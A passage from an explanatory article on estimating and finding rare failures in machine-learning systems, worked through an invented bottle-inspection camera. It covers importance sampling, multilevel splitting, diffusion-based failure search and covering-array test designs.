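or 24 wrong decisions a day on a line that fills 20,000 bottles. The standard error, which measures how much the estimate would typically vary if she repeated the whole test, is

√(0.0012 × 0.9988/10,000) ≈ 0.00035,

or about 0.035 percentage points. The exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06% to 0.21%. At a true rate of 0.06%, 12 or more errors would occur only 2.5% of the time, and at a true rate of 0.21%, 12 or fewer would. The interval extends further upwards than downwards because a count as small as 12 does not follow a symmetric distribution. With no errors at all, the tester would use the rule of three.

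Narrowing the interval takes many more images. Wiesbrock gives the number needed for a margin of ±d as approximately

n = (1.96/d)² × p,

where p is the failure rate. For a margin of 0.02 points, the tester needs about 115,000 images.

These calculations, like the rule of three, assume that cases are independent, so the interval would be too narrow if she made all 10,000 images from photographs of 200 bottles. Zhao (2026) warns in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that 2,000 related observations can contain much less information than 2,000 independent ones.

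### The same camera in another factory

Suppose that all 12 errors occurred under glare. About 100 of the 10,000 images had glare, so the camera failed on 12% of them and on none of the others. The overall rate is

0.01 × 0.12 + 0.99 × 0 = 0.0012.

A second factory buys the same camera for a hall with large windows, where glare affects 5% of the bottles. Its failure rate is

0.05 × 0.12 + 0.95 × 0 = 0.006,

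or 0.6%, which is five times as high and well outside the confidence interval. The first factory's test was correct, but its result applies only to a place with 1% glare.

More runs would not have corrected the estimate for the second factory. With a million images from the first factory's profile, the tester would expect 1,200 errors and an interval from 0.113% to 0.127%, which would look much more precise but still be wrong for the second factory. Zhao makes the same point about large language models, where more observations reduce the sampling error in a reliability estimate but don't correct an unrepresentative profile. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* that more observations don't correct an inaccurate simulator either.

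The second factory doesn't have to repeat the test, because the tester recorded the conditions of every case. She can combine the failure rate for each condition with that condition's share at the second factory, as Wiesbrock recommends for old test results that follow the wrong mix. But the 12% comes from only 100 images, and its 95% interval runs from 6.4% to 20%, so the second factory's failure rate could be anywhere from about 0.3% to 1%. For a better estimate, she should generate more images with glare and use weights to correct for their larger share.

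*CUBICS* (2026) applies a similar method to a perception system while it runs. In a simulated trial, rain, wind and time of day defined eight situations, each with its own failure rate. The system kept updating its estimates of how often each condition occurred.

Developers seldom know the profile before release. *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing* (2013) suggests that similar software and market research can provide a rough estimate, and warns that the best way to divide tests under one profile may work poorly under another. The process in *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (2020) therefore finds the parts of the profile that are most sensitive to change and assigns extra tests to them.

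The camera's failure rate is especially sensitive to glare, rising by 0.12 percentage points for each additional percentage point of glare. The engineer estimated glare at 1%, but if the true figure could be anywhere from 0.5% to 2%, the failure rate could be anywhere from 0.06% to 0.24%. That range is slightly wider than the confidence interval, which doesn't account for errors in the profile. The factory would learn more from measuring glare for a month than from generating another 10,000 images.

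### Which factors matter

Sensitivity analysis uses the results to measure how much each factor affects the output. A common measure is the Sobol index. Let Y be 1 if the camera makes an error and 0 if it doesn't. The first-order Sobol index of a factor X is the share of the variance of Y that the factor explains on its own:

S = Var(E[Y | X])/Var(Y).

E[Y | X] is the average of Y among cases with the same value of X, which here is the failure rate at that value. The total index also includes the variance that the factor explains in combination with others:

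T = 1 − Var(E[Y | all factors except X])/Var(Y).

Suppose that the camera fails under glare exactly when the tilt is above 5 degrees, which is true of 12% of the bottles, and that all the factors in this example are independent. The variance of Y is 0.0012 × 0.9988 ≈ 0.0012. The failure rate is 12% with glare and zero without it, and the variance of these two rates around their average is

0.01 × 0.12² − 0.0012² ≈ 0.00014.

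Dividing this by the variance of Y gives a first-order index of about 0.12.

| Factor (invented) | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Glare | 0.12 | 0.99 |
| Tilt | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| Light, blur and wetness | 0 | 0 |

Every error involves glare, but glare's first-order index is low because 88% of the images with glare cause no error. A tester who looked only at first-order indices might conclude that no factor matters much. The total indices are more informative when failures are rare and need several conditions at once. Here, the factory could see from them that keeping the bottles upright would also solve the problem.

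To estimate a first-order index, the tester can run pairs of cases that share the value of one factor and have new random values for all the others. The correlation between the paired results estimates the index. Kawafi's *How do you unit test an ML model?* points to a function for Sobol indices in SciPy, a free software library. With only 12 errors, the estimates would be very unreliable. It may be better to use the probability the model gave to the correct answer as Y, which varies from image to image even when the model is right.

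Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026) explain in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* that Sobol indices are no longer shares of the variance when the factors depend on one another. If blur causes errors and dim bottles are usually blurred, light will have a positive first-order index even if it makes no difference to the model. Shapley effects are an alternative, calculated by adding the factors one at a time in every possible order and averaging how much more variance each one explains when added. They are never negative and add up to 1. But a factor with no effect of its own, such as light in this example, can still have a positive Shapley effect, so the tester should check an important result by varying that factor alone.

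### How widely the results vary

Uncertainty analysis describes the spread of the outputs. At a failure rate of 0.12%, the factory expects 24 wrong decisions a day. If errors occur independently, about 95% of days will have between 15 and 34. But if the glare comes from low sun, it might affect 5% of the bottles on one day in five and none on the others. Glare would still affect 1% of bottles on average, but the camera would make about 120 errors on each sunny day and none on the rest. One inspector assigned to recheck 40 bottles a day would be unable to keep up every week. The tester has to simulate whole days rather than separate bottles to find this out.

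*FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) simulates longer histories, because a model's decisions can change the inputs it receives later. In its lending example, a rejected applicant applies elsewhere, the extra credit checks lower the applicant's score, and the next application is more likely to fail. FairSense repeats the simulation many times for each combination of settings, measures how unfair the outcomes become, and uses sensitivity analysis to find the settings that affect unfairness most. Developers who don't know exactly how much a rejection lowers a score can vary that amount as another factor.

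FairSense stops repeating a history once the 95% margin of error is below 5% of the average. This rule is sensible when an outcome varies moderately between runs, but it requires a very large sample when failures are rare. The bottle camera would need about 1.28 million images.

### Sampling evenly over the ranges

A tester who mainly wants to discover failures can ignore the expected profile and draw each factor uniformly from its permitted range. In the bottle data, only about one bottle in 10,000 has a tilt above 9 degrees and wetness above 24%. Those values cover 40% of the range for tilt and 40% of the range for wetness, so uniform sampling puts

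0.4 × 0.4 = 16%

of the cases there, or 1,600 in 10,000. If a camera failed on 30% of such bottles and on no others, uniform sampling would find about 480 errors, while sampling from the profile would probably find none. The error rate of 4.8% in the uniform sample would greatly overstate the risk, because the rate in use would be only 0.003%.

*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) simulated a car and an intruding vehicle at an intersection, drawing both vehicles' starting distances and speeds uniformly from set ranges. The simulations ran on a computer cluster for three weeks. Of the four scenarios, the one with the lowest failure rate had 1,028 failures in 707.2 million runs, or about 1.5 per million. The one with the highest had 1,892 in 2.5 million, a rate about 500 times as high. These rates are precise, but they don't estimate the risk in traffic,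 because real speeds may not be spread evenly over those ranges and the researchers chose the amount of sensor noise to produce a reasonable number of failures.

Uniform sampling doesn't always find more failures. Zhao and colleagues compared testing that follows the profile with testing that divides its effort equally among parts of the input space, and found that neither is always better. For example, suppose the bottle camera's four original factors are divided into 625 cells of equal size, and failures occur in a tenth of one cell. Ten thousand uniform draws have about a 20% chance of missing the failures. The same number of draws from the profile will almost certainly find them if that cell makes up 2% of production, but will miss them about 90% of the time if it makes up 0.01%. The two methods do equally well when the cell makes up 1/625 of production, or 0.16%.

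Finding more kinds of failure also may not reduce risk much. Zhao cites a study of IBM software in which many faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Removing 100 such faults prevents about 0.02 failures a year, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years prevents 0.2. Zhao therefore distinguishes debug testing, which looks for faults to fix, from acceptance testing, which estimates how reliable a system will be in use. A tester can do both by testing on a uniform sample during development and on a sample from the profile before release.

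### Random data with chosen properties

In *Parameterizing Random Test Data According to Equivalence Classes*, Murphy, Kaiser and Arias of Columbia University presented an early way to generate random data for testing machine-learning software without an input profile. They tested programs that rank electrical devices by how likely they are to fail. The real data had many repeated and missing values, which might cause errors in a program that relies on sorting. Their generator filled a table with random whole numbers, but let the tester set the number of rows and columns, whether values could repeat, and the percentage of missing values. The tester could therefore examine one property at a time or combine several.

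Testing with repeated values showed that one of three versions of a ranking program handled ties differently from the other two. When the researchers removed up to half of the values, all three versions gave different results, because the published algorithm did not specify how to handle missing values. Another bug, a misused global variable, appeared only in data with both repeated and missing values.

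Murphy and colleagues were looking for faults in the programs that learn. Random numbers contain no pattern to learn, so they can't be used to measure how often a trained model gives wrong answers. The researchers acknowledged that their data lacked the correlations found in real data, and suggested adding them. A copula could supply the correlations between columns, but the tester would also need a realistic relationship between the columns and the labels.

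### Stress scenarios from banking

Random draws from a profile contain few extreme cases, and banks have long tested such cases separately. As Clark describes it, the US Federal Reserve gives large banks a handful of scenarios, such as a two-percentage-point rise in interest rates, and each bank calculates the effect on its balance sheet. Clark thinks a few fixed scenarios are not enough to find a system's limits. He prefers to combine them with Monte Carlo sampling, varying the conditions until the system breaks and then setting its operating limits some way below that point. He compares this to increasing the load on a simulated aeroplane until its wings come off.

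Mangalik gives the example of testing a financial model on a 10% increase in unemployment. There may be no recorded data for such an economy, so the tester has to generate it. The hosts say that Monte Carlo sampling tests robustness across good and bad conditions, while stress scenarios test resilience under bad ones. Clark mentions perhaps 1,000 runs for each variation of a parameter. He considers the method more useful during development than afterward, when developers can no longer change the model's settings.

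This advice comes from professional experience, and the AI Fundamentalists report no experiment comparing the combined method with either part alone. In *The Case for Monte Carlo Simulations*, risk modeller Tony Hughes also recommends Monte Carlo simulation as a supplement to written stress scenarios, but he is more cautious about extremes. He is reasonably confident in a simulated 90th or perhaps 99th percentile of losses, but much less confident in the 99.99th.

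For the bottle camera, a stress scenario might be a partial power cut that reduces the light to 350 lux. The tester fixes the light at that level and must draw the other factors at random from their distribution in a dim hall. With the copula from the earlier example, the median blur at 350 lux is about 2.2 pixels, compared with 0.7 in normal operation. If she only darkened ordinary photographs, they would have too little blur and the test would be too easy. The 2.2-pixel figure is an extrapolation, because the darkest photograph in the dataset was taken at 390 lux. She could check it by dimming the lights for an hour and photographing some bottles.

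## How can tests reach failures too rare for ordinary sampling?

The invented bottle camera made 12 errors on 10,000 generated images, which was enough for a rough estimate of its failure rate. If it failed on only one image in a million, a test of 10,000 images would have a 99% chance of finding no failures. Testers can reach such rare failures by steering the sampling towards them, but then they have to work out how often the failures would occur in ordinary use.

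### The cost of plain sampling

With N independent cases and a failure rate of p, the standard error of the estimated rate is √(p(1 − p)/N). Dividing this by p gives the relative error:

√((1 − p)/(pN)) ≈ 1/√(pN).

If each case fails with probability p, a test of N cases is expected to find pN failures, and the precision of the estimated failure rate depends on that number. Twelve failures give a relative error of 1/√12, or 29%. Reducing the error to 10% takes 100 failures, which requires 100 million cases if one in a million fails. The same arithmetic applies to a harmful answer that a chatbot gives once in a million conversations.

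Some simulators are far too slow for this. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, needed about 26 hours for 2,000 simulations of a truck. At that pace, 100 million would take about 150 years. The traffic simulator in *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* is much simpler and completed about 771 million runs in the three weeks of computing described earlier. Those runs produced at least 1,000 failures in each of the four scenarios, enough for a relative error of about 3%.

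### Different goals

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes three tasks. Falsification means finding any case in which the system violates a stated requirement. Most-likely failure analysis means finding the failure with the highest probability, given a model of how often each disturbance occurs. Failure probability estimation means estimating how often the system fails overall. Developers also want to find varied failures, because fixing one kind may leave the others in place.

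A method that is good at finding failures may not show how often they occur. If a search program causes a collision in nine out of ten simulations, developers have plenty of failures to study, but they still don't know whether such a collision would happen once a week or once a century.

Most methods for rare failures need a score that measures how close each case came to failing. For collisions, Corso and colleagues describe the miss distance, the smallest gap between the vehicles, as a common choice. For the bottle camera, the tester could subtract the model's score for the right answer from its score for the wrong one. A result of −8 is a confident right answer, −0.5 is a near miss, and anything above 0 is an error. Plain sampling doesn't use the difference between −8 and −0.5, although cases close to a near miss are good ones to check for errors.

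### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the tester draws dangerous cases more often than they occur and gives each case x a weight to compensate:

w(x) = p(x)/q(x).

Here p(x) is the probability of the case under the input profile, and q(x) is its probability under the distribution she draws from. To estimate the failure rate, she adds up the weights of the failing cases and divides by the total number of cases drawn. A case she draws 50 times as often as it occurs counts one fiftieth as much.

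In the earlier example, glare affects 1% of the bottles, and the camera fails on 12% of those and on no others. Now suppose the tester draws a bottle with glare half the time.

| Images (invented) | Share in use | Share in the test | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| With glare | 1% | 50% | 0.02 |
| Without glare | 99% | 50% | 1.98 |

About 5,000 of the 10,000 images have glare, and about 600 of them fail. The estimate is

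600 × 0.02/10,000 = 0.0012,

which is 0.12% as before. The standard error is now

√((0.5 × 0.12 × 0.02² − 0.0012²)/10,000) ≈ 0.00005,

or about 0.005 percentage points instead of 0.035. Plain sampling would need about 530,000 images to be equally precise.

The method is risky when failures occur in conditions the tester has barely sampled. If one image without glare fails, it adds 1.98/10,000, or about 0.02 percentage points, to the estimate, as much as 99 failures under glare. The estimate rises from 0.12% to 0.14%, an increase of four standard errors.

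Drawing glare even more often makes this worse. With glare in 99% of the draws, the standard error falls to about 0.003 points, but an image without glare now has a weight of 99, so a single failure on one would raise the estimate from 0.12% to 1.11%. Suppose the camera fails on one in 500 bottles without glare, which makes the true failure rate 0.32%. Only about 100 test images lack glare, so there is an 82% chance that none of them fails. The tester would then report 0.12% with a tiny standard error, because she calculates that error from the same sample, which contains none of these failures. She can reduce this risk by always drawing a fixed share of cases from the ordinary profile. If that share is half, no weight can exceed 2.

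The ideal q would be the distribution of the failures. Every case would then fail and have a weight equal to the failure rate, so a single draw would give the exact answer. But to construct it, the tester would already have to know where all the failures are and how often they occur. Practical methods approximate it in stages. The cross-entropy method, for example, draws some cases, fits a simple distribution (such as a normal distribution) to those that came closest to failing, then draws new cases from the fitted distribution and repeats.

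Weights also become erratic when a case consists of many random numbers, because the weights for the separate numbers multiply. Suppose the tester shifts each number's distribution slightly, so that the average squared weight per number is 1.1 instead of 1. With four independent numbers, the average squared weight for the whole case is 1.1⁴ ≈ 1.46, and 10,000 weighted draws are roughly as informative as 6,800 ordinary ones. With 100 numbers, it is about 13,800, and the same 10,000 draws are less informative than a single ordinary one. Because of this poor scaling, *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) uses multilevel splitting instead.

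### Multilevel splitting

Kahn and Harris published the idea of splitting in 1951, in a paper on particle transmission. The tester reaches a rare event through a series of events that are each fairly common. With a score S that is at least 0 when the model fails, and levels L₁, L₂ and so on that rise towards 0, the failure probability is

P(S ≥ 0) = P(S ≥ L₁) × P(S ≥ L₂ given S ≥ L₁) × … × P(S ≥ 0 given S ≥ the last level before 0).

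Six factors of 0.1 multiply to one in a million. Estimating a probability of 0.1 with a relative error of 10% takes only about 900 independent cases.

The adaptive version, which Webb and colleagues used, chooses the levels as it goes. For the bottle camera it would work like this:

1. Draw 10,000 cases from the input profile and compute their scores.
2. Set the first level at the score that the top 10% of cases reach, say −6.
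3. Discard the other 9,000 cases and copy the survivors at random until there are 10,000 again.
4. Change every copy in many small random steps, for example by slightly altering its light or tilt. Reject any step that takes the score below the level. If a step leads to less common conditions, accept it only with a probability equal to the ratio of the new conditions' frequency to the old.
5. Set a new level from the new cases and repeat until the level reaches 0.
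6. Multiply the shares of cases that reached each level.

Suppose that after five rounds the level is −0.7, and 23% of the cases at that level are errors. The estimated failure rate is 0.1⁵ × 0.23, or 2.3 in a million. The tester also has about 2,300 failing images to examine, although many will resemble one another because they descend from the same few cases. Step 4 reduces that resemblance. Without it, the second round would contain about ten identical copies of each survivor and no new information.

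Webb and colleagues first tried splitting on a small network that takes six inputs and predicts whether two cars will collide. Earlier researchers had written 500 requirements for this network and checked each one by formal verification, which proves mathematically whether any input can violate it. Verification showed that 172 could be violated. Splitting found violations of all 172 and none of the other 328. Plain sampling with 10 billion draws per requirement missed the 8 rarest violations and took about three minutes per requirement, versus about three seconds for splitting. Where plain sampling found enough violations for a reliable estimate, the two methods' estimates agreed.

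Webb and colleagues also estimated how often random noise in the pixels would change an image classifier's answer. The largest network they tested had about 2 million parameters and was trained on small photographs from 100 classes. Each estimate took five to fifteen minutes, compared with about an hour for 5 million plain samples, and the results again agreed where both methods worked. The algorithm would run forever if failure were impossible, so they stopped it at a minimum probability and treated anything lower as zero. In one experiment that minimum was e^(−250), or about 2.7 × 10^(−109).

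That experiment also showed why a probability can be more useful than a yes-or-no answer. It tracked a digit classifier during training to withstand noise of up to 0.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The classifier's resistance to noise of 0.2 improved, but its resistance to noise of 0.3 began to decline after about 20 rounds of training. All these probabilities are for noise spread evenly over a range, not for the noise expected in use.

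Splitting also takes more model runs than the number of levels suggests, because every small step in the fourth stage requires another run. The collision experiment used 10,000 cases with 1,000 steps each, so one level takes 10 million runs. Six levels take 60 million, not much below the 100 million that plain sampling needs for a one-in-a-million failure. For a one-in-a-trillion failure, splitting needs about 120 million runs, while plain sampling needs 100 trillion. Webb and colleagues found that 100 steps did almost as well as 1,000 on the collision network, but image classifiers needed more steps, especially for rarer failures.

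### Programs that learn to cause failures

When each simulation takes most of a minute, even 10 million runs are infeasible. Some newer methods therefore train a program to produce failures, without estimating how often those failures occur.

Adaptive stress testing uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to increase its reward. The program controls a disturbance, such as the error in a vehicle's sensor readings at each moment. In the version that Warner and colleagues used, the reward for each disturbance is the logarithm of its probability, so less likely disturbances reduce the total reward more. If the simulation ends without a collision, the program also receives a penalty that grows with the miss distance. It therefore learns to cause collisions with the most probable sensor errors it can find.

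Diffusion-based failure sampling is meant to find varied failures. A diffusion model, the kind of network behind most image generators, turns random noise into realistic samples through many small corrections. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* uses one to generate sequences of sensor errors for a car that meets another vehicle at an intersection. Training requires no recorded accidents. The model generates a batch of error sequences, the simulator runs them, and the model trains on the 10% that brought the vehicles closest together, so the next batch should bring them closer still. This resembles the rising levels in splitting, but without tracking the probabilities.

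*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation* compares the generated samples with the failures from the 771 million plain simulations. Coverage measures, from 0 to 1, how much of the variety in those failures the samples reproduce.

| Other vehicle comes from | Plain sampling: collisions per million | Diffusion: share of collisions | Cross-entropy: share of collisions | Diffusion: coverage | Cross-entropy: coverage |
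|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1.5 | 21.3% | 0% | 0.80 | none found |
| West | 22 | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| East | 93 | 1.6% | 1.4% | 0.78 | 0.38 |
| North | 757 | 0.5% | 1.3% | 0.90 | 0.48 |

In the south scenario, the diffusion model produced collisions about 147,000 times as often as plain sampling. The cross-entropy method found none there, probably because it fits a single normal distribution and the failures are widely scattered. In the north scenario, after 90 hours of training, the diffusion model produced collisions only about six times as often as plain sampling.

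A model can generate a higher share of collisions but less variety among them. In a follow-up, *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, Wang, Schlichting and Kochenderfer (2025) trained a faster model that imitates the first one in a single step. In the north scenario, its share of collisions rose from 0.5% to 2.3%, but its coverage fell from 0.90 to 0.20. They had also tried to train one model for all four scenarios, but failures from the north soon dominated its training data, and it overlooked failures from the other directions.

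### A commercial truck

In the intersection study, both vehicles followed the Intelligent Driver Model, a simple formula for driving in traffic. Warner and colleagues wanted to know whether the same methods work on a commercial driving system for trucks. Torc Robotics supported the study, and three of its employees are co-authors.

In the simulation, a vehicle cuts in front of a truck, and random errors distort the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. With ordinary sampling, the Intelligent Driver Model crashed in 40.1% of runs, and the commercial system crashed in none.

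| Commercial system | Plain sampling | Adaptive stress testing | Diffusion-based sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training runs | none | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Test runs | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Test runs with a collision | 0% | 94.6% | about 3% |
| Computing cost per collision | – | $0.02 | $0.52 |

Even counting their training, both methods found collisions in fewer runs than the 2,000 in which plain sampling found none. By the rule of three, those 2,000 runs only show that the failure rate is probably below 0.15%. The two trained programs don't narrow this range, because they distort the sensor errors on purpose and Warner and colleagues did not use weights to correct for that. The sensor errors the researchers assumed are also an upper limit for an acceptable sensor rather than measurements of a real one, so even an exact failure probability would not be a crash rate on the road.

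Adaptive stress testing has far better results in the table, but nearly all its collisions followed a similar pattern and relied on much less likely sensor errors than those from the diffusion model. The program had also learned to push the perceived position to the right before the collision, although this did not help cause the collision. Results depended heavily on the settings. In short trial runs, changing only the learning rate, which controls how much the program adjusts after each result, lowered the share of collisions from 96% to 3%.

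The diffusion model's nine collisions were more informative. In four of them, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the crash. The other five were mistakes by the driving system. Any generated failure is worth checking in a similar way, since an unavoidable crash gives developers nothing to fix in the braking decision. The study covers only one kind of manoeuvre, with and without small changes in distance.

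### Tilting the input distribution

Another way to steer the sampling is exponential tilting, which multiplies the probability of each case by a factor that grows with its score:

p_β(x) = p(x) × e^(βS(x))/Z.

The number β sets the strength of the tilt, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the bottle example, suppose S is 1 with glare and 0 without. With β = 4.6, the factor for glare is about 99. This raises the weight of images with glare from 0.01 to 0.99, which matches the weight of images without glare. The two kinds of image become equally likely, as in the importance sampling example. Among all distributions with the same average score, the tilted one is closest to the original by a standard measure of difference between distributions.

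*Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)* (Khandait, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) combines tilting with a diffusion model. The model first learns from up to 4,000 examples which inputs and system behaviours occur together. A second network learns to predict the score and steers the diffusion model towards high-scoring cases. The program simulates one of these cases, updates the second network and repeats until it finds a failure. It then stops, so it does not estimate the probability of failure or look for different kinds of failure.

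Khandait and colleagues compared DIFFTILT with FReaK, an established search method, in ten runs per requirement. One requirement is that five cars in a row all keep a minimum distance. DIFFTILT found a violation in every run, after an average of 10 to 18 simulations, while FReaK needed about 110. On three requirements for an automatic transmission, DIFFTILT never found a violation, although FReaK always did, after an average of two to nine simulations. Two of these three concern gear changes, where many different inputs have the same score, so the score can't guide the search. They also prove that tilting makes failures more common only if it gives failures larger factors, on average, than other cases.

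The simulation counts also exclude the 4,000 examples used for training. FReaK needed a total of about 350 simulations to violate all six requirements for the row of cars once each, so the training examples would be worthwhile only for someone who wants to check many more requirements on the same system.

Tilting can also produce a probability if the program tracks the weights. In *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo*, Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues (2026) update each sample's weight at every step of the diffusion process. When a few samples hold most of the weight, the program replaces low-weight samples with copies of high-weight ones, much as in splitting. They tested this on a diffusion model of the climate by estimating the probability of an unusually hot and dry July in the Pacific Northwest. To reach the same precision, plain sampling would have needed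 9 times as much computation for an event with a probability of 3 in 1,000, and 1,413 times as much for one with a probability of 14 in a million. The average estimates were within 4% of those from about 10 million plain samples.

These are probabilities of weather in a model's output, and the researchers did not test the method on another system's failures. To use it on the bottle camera, a tester would need a smooth score for the camera's errors and a diffusion model that generates each kind of bottle image as often as it occurs in use.

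| Method | Finds a failure | Finds varied failures | Estimates the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | If failures are common enough | Yes, as often as they occur | Yes |
| Importance sampling | Yes | Only where the tester samples enough | Yes |
| Multilevel splitting | Yes | Partly, since many cases are related | Yes |
| Adaptive stress testing | Yes, preferably a likely one | Poorly | No |
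| Diffusion-based failure sampling | Yes | Yes, with gaps | No |
| DIFFTILT | Yes, then stops | No | No |
| Weighted diffusion (Subedi and colleagues) | Yes | Yes, if the steering reaches them | Yes |

### Failure regions that the search never reaches

All the steered methods can miss a group of failures without any sign of it. In the west scenario at the intersection, the diffusion model's coverage was only 0.43. The researchers knew this because they had 1,083 failures from 50 million plain simulations to compare with. A tester who uses the method because plain sampling would take too many simulations has no such reference.

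An isolated failure region is the hardest to find. Suppose the bottle camera fails under glare on one image in 100 million, and its scores rise steadily as conditions approach those failures. It also fails on a particular embossed logo, which appears on one image in a million. Without the logo, the camera gives the right answer with confidence for the same bottle in the same conditions, so no near misses lead the search to this failure.

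If the tester runs multilevel splitting with 10,000 cases, there is a 99% chance that none of the starting cases has the logo. The survivors of each round then move closer to the glare failures, and small changes to light or tilt never add a logo. She gets an estimate of one in 100 million, when the true rate is about one in a million. If she repeats the procedure 30 times, there is a 74% chance that no run starts with the logo, in which case the 30 estimates will agree closely but all be too low. If one run does include it, copies of that image replace the other cases, and that run's estimate jumps to about one in 10,000, which is 100 times too high. The estimator is unbiased, meaning that these errors average out over a very large number of runs, but this is little help to someone who runs it once.

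She can improve her chances of finding a failure by starting from varied cases, including the rare ones she found in the dataset, and by using more than one score. She can also plant a known failure, such as by altering the model to fail on a certain logo, and check whether the search finds that failure. Formal verification could rule out hidden failures in a small network, but Corso and colleagues consider networks with millions of parameters generally too large for it.

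Plain sampling is slow, but it doesn't depend on a score. If 3 million ordinary draws produce no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about one in a million on the total failure rate, wherever the failures are. With 30,000 failure-free draws, the bound is one in 10,000, and any claim of a lower rate assumes that the search reached every important failure region.

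## When is a designed experiment better than random sampling?

Random sampling works well when each test takes almost no time. In the invented factory, a worker who sets up a real bottle has to dim the lamps, set the tilt and spray the glass. At ten minutes per bottle, 3 million tests would take 57 years. A tester with time for only a few dozen bottles does better with a designed experiment, a plan that sets in advance which values of each factor (called levels) she will test together.

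### Changing one factor at a time

An obvious plan is to change one factor at a time, returning each to its normal setting before changing the next. Suppose the tester measures these error rates for the bottle camera, with the same number of photographs in each cell.

| Invented error rates | No blur | 4 pixels of blur |
|---|---|---|
| 750 lux | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| 350 lux | 1.0% | 12.0% |

Changing one factor at a time gives her only three of these four results. Dim light and blur each add 0.5 percentage points to the error rate when alone, so she would expect a rate of about 1.5% with both. The actual rate is 12%, because dimming the light adds 0.5 points on sharp images but 11 on blurred ones. Statisticians call it an interaction when the effect of one factor depends on the level of another.

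*Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2019) shows interactions between factors in a network that detects road users in simulated camera images. When a car and a pedestrian's trousers were blue, the network detected both the car and the pedestrian. When both were white, it missed the car. With a different model of car, also white, it detected the car but missed the pedestrian. The car's colour alone therefore does not explain why the network missed the first white car.

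A full factorial design tests every combination of levels, so it reveals all the interactions between the factors. It also uses more of the photographs in each comparison than the one-at-a-time plan does. If the tester divides 4,000 photographs equally among the four cells, she can use all 4,000 to compare dim with normal light, and all 4,000 again to compare blurred with sharp images. If she divides them equally among the three settings of the one-at-a-time plan, she can use only about 2,670 for each comparison.

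The drawback is growth. Four factors at three levels have 3⁴ = 81 combinations, ten factors have 59,049 and thirteen have about 1.6 million.

### Nine tests for 54 pairs

A covering array is a set of tests in which every combination of levels of any t factors appears at least once, where t is called the array's strength. It is much smaller than the set of tests needed to try every combination of all the factors. The idea comes from testing ordinary software, where few failures depend on many conditions at once. Tuncali and colleagues cite studies of real programs in which testing combinations of two to four inputs was enough to find more than 90% of failures.

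With four factors, the tester can choose two in six ways. Each choice has 3 × 3 = 9 combinations of levels, which makes 54 pairs in all. A single test contains six of them, one for each choice of two factors, so she needs at least 54/6 = 9 tests. These nine are enough:

| Test | Light (lux) | Blur (pixels) | Tilt (degrees) | Wetness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 300 | 3 | 7.5 | 20 |
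| 3 | 300 | 6 | 15 | 40 |
| 4 | 750 | 0 | 7.5 | 40 |
| 5 | 750 | 3 | 15 | 0 |
| 6 | 750 | 6 | 0 | 20 |
| 7 | 1,200 | 0 | 15 | 20 |
| 8 | 1,200 | 3 | 0 | 40 |
| 9 | 1,200 | 6 | 7.5 | 0 |

In any two columns, each of the nine possible pairs appears in exactly one row. This kind of design saves more tests as the number of factors increases. For thirteen factors at three levels each, 15 tests can contain every pair. Lanus and Freeman note in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* that the size of a covering array grows only logarithmically with the number of factors.

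However, the array may miss a failure that needs three conditions at once. Its nine tests contain only 36 of the 4 × 27 = 108 combinations of three levels. Suppose bright light on a bottle that is tilted 15 degrees and 40% wet produces a reflection that looks like a crack. The array includes bright light with that tilt (test 7), bright light with that wetness (test 8), and that tilt with that wetness (test 3), but never all three together. An array of strength 3 contains all 108 combinations but takes 27 tests.

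Each row needs more than one bottle, because a trained model's output also depends on the individual bottle. If the camera fails on 30% of bottles under the conditions of test 3, testing a single bottle has a 70% chance of missing the problem. With ten different bottles, that chance falls to about 3%.

A failed test doesn't show which pair of levels caused it. Test 3 contains six pairs that appear nowhere else in the array, so the other eight results can't rule any of them out. To narrow down the cause, the tester can change one factor at a time, repeating test 3 with normal light, then with a dry bottle and so on, and note which changes make the errors disappear. Lanus and Freeman mention locating arrays, which are larger designs that identify the responsible combination, but know of no one who has used such methods on AI systems. One strong factor can also hide the effects of the others.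 If 6 pixels of blur always cause errors, tests 3, 6 and 9 fail whatever the other factors do, and the tester learns nothing about the other pairs in those rows.

The nine tests allow a fair comparison of each factor's levels if the factors don't interact, because each light level appears once with every level of blur, tilt and wetness. If the factors interact, the comparison mixes the effect of light with interactions among the other factors. Separating them takes a larger design, up to the full 81 tests.

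### Spreading tests over continuous ranges

Testing only three levels leaves wide gaps. A camera that fails only between 8% and 10% wetness could pass all nine tests, because they use only wetness levels of 0%, 20% and 40%. Space-filling designs spread the tests across the whole range instead.

To make a Latin hypercube of nine tests, the tester divides each factor's range into nine equal intervals and uses each interval once, shuffling the order separately for each factor. Each factor then takes nine different values instead of three. An unlucky shuffle can still leave large gaps. If light and blur were shuffled into the same order, the tests would include no dim, blurred images or bright, sharp ones. Software therefore often generates many designs and keeps one whose points lie far apart.

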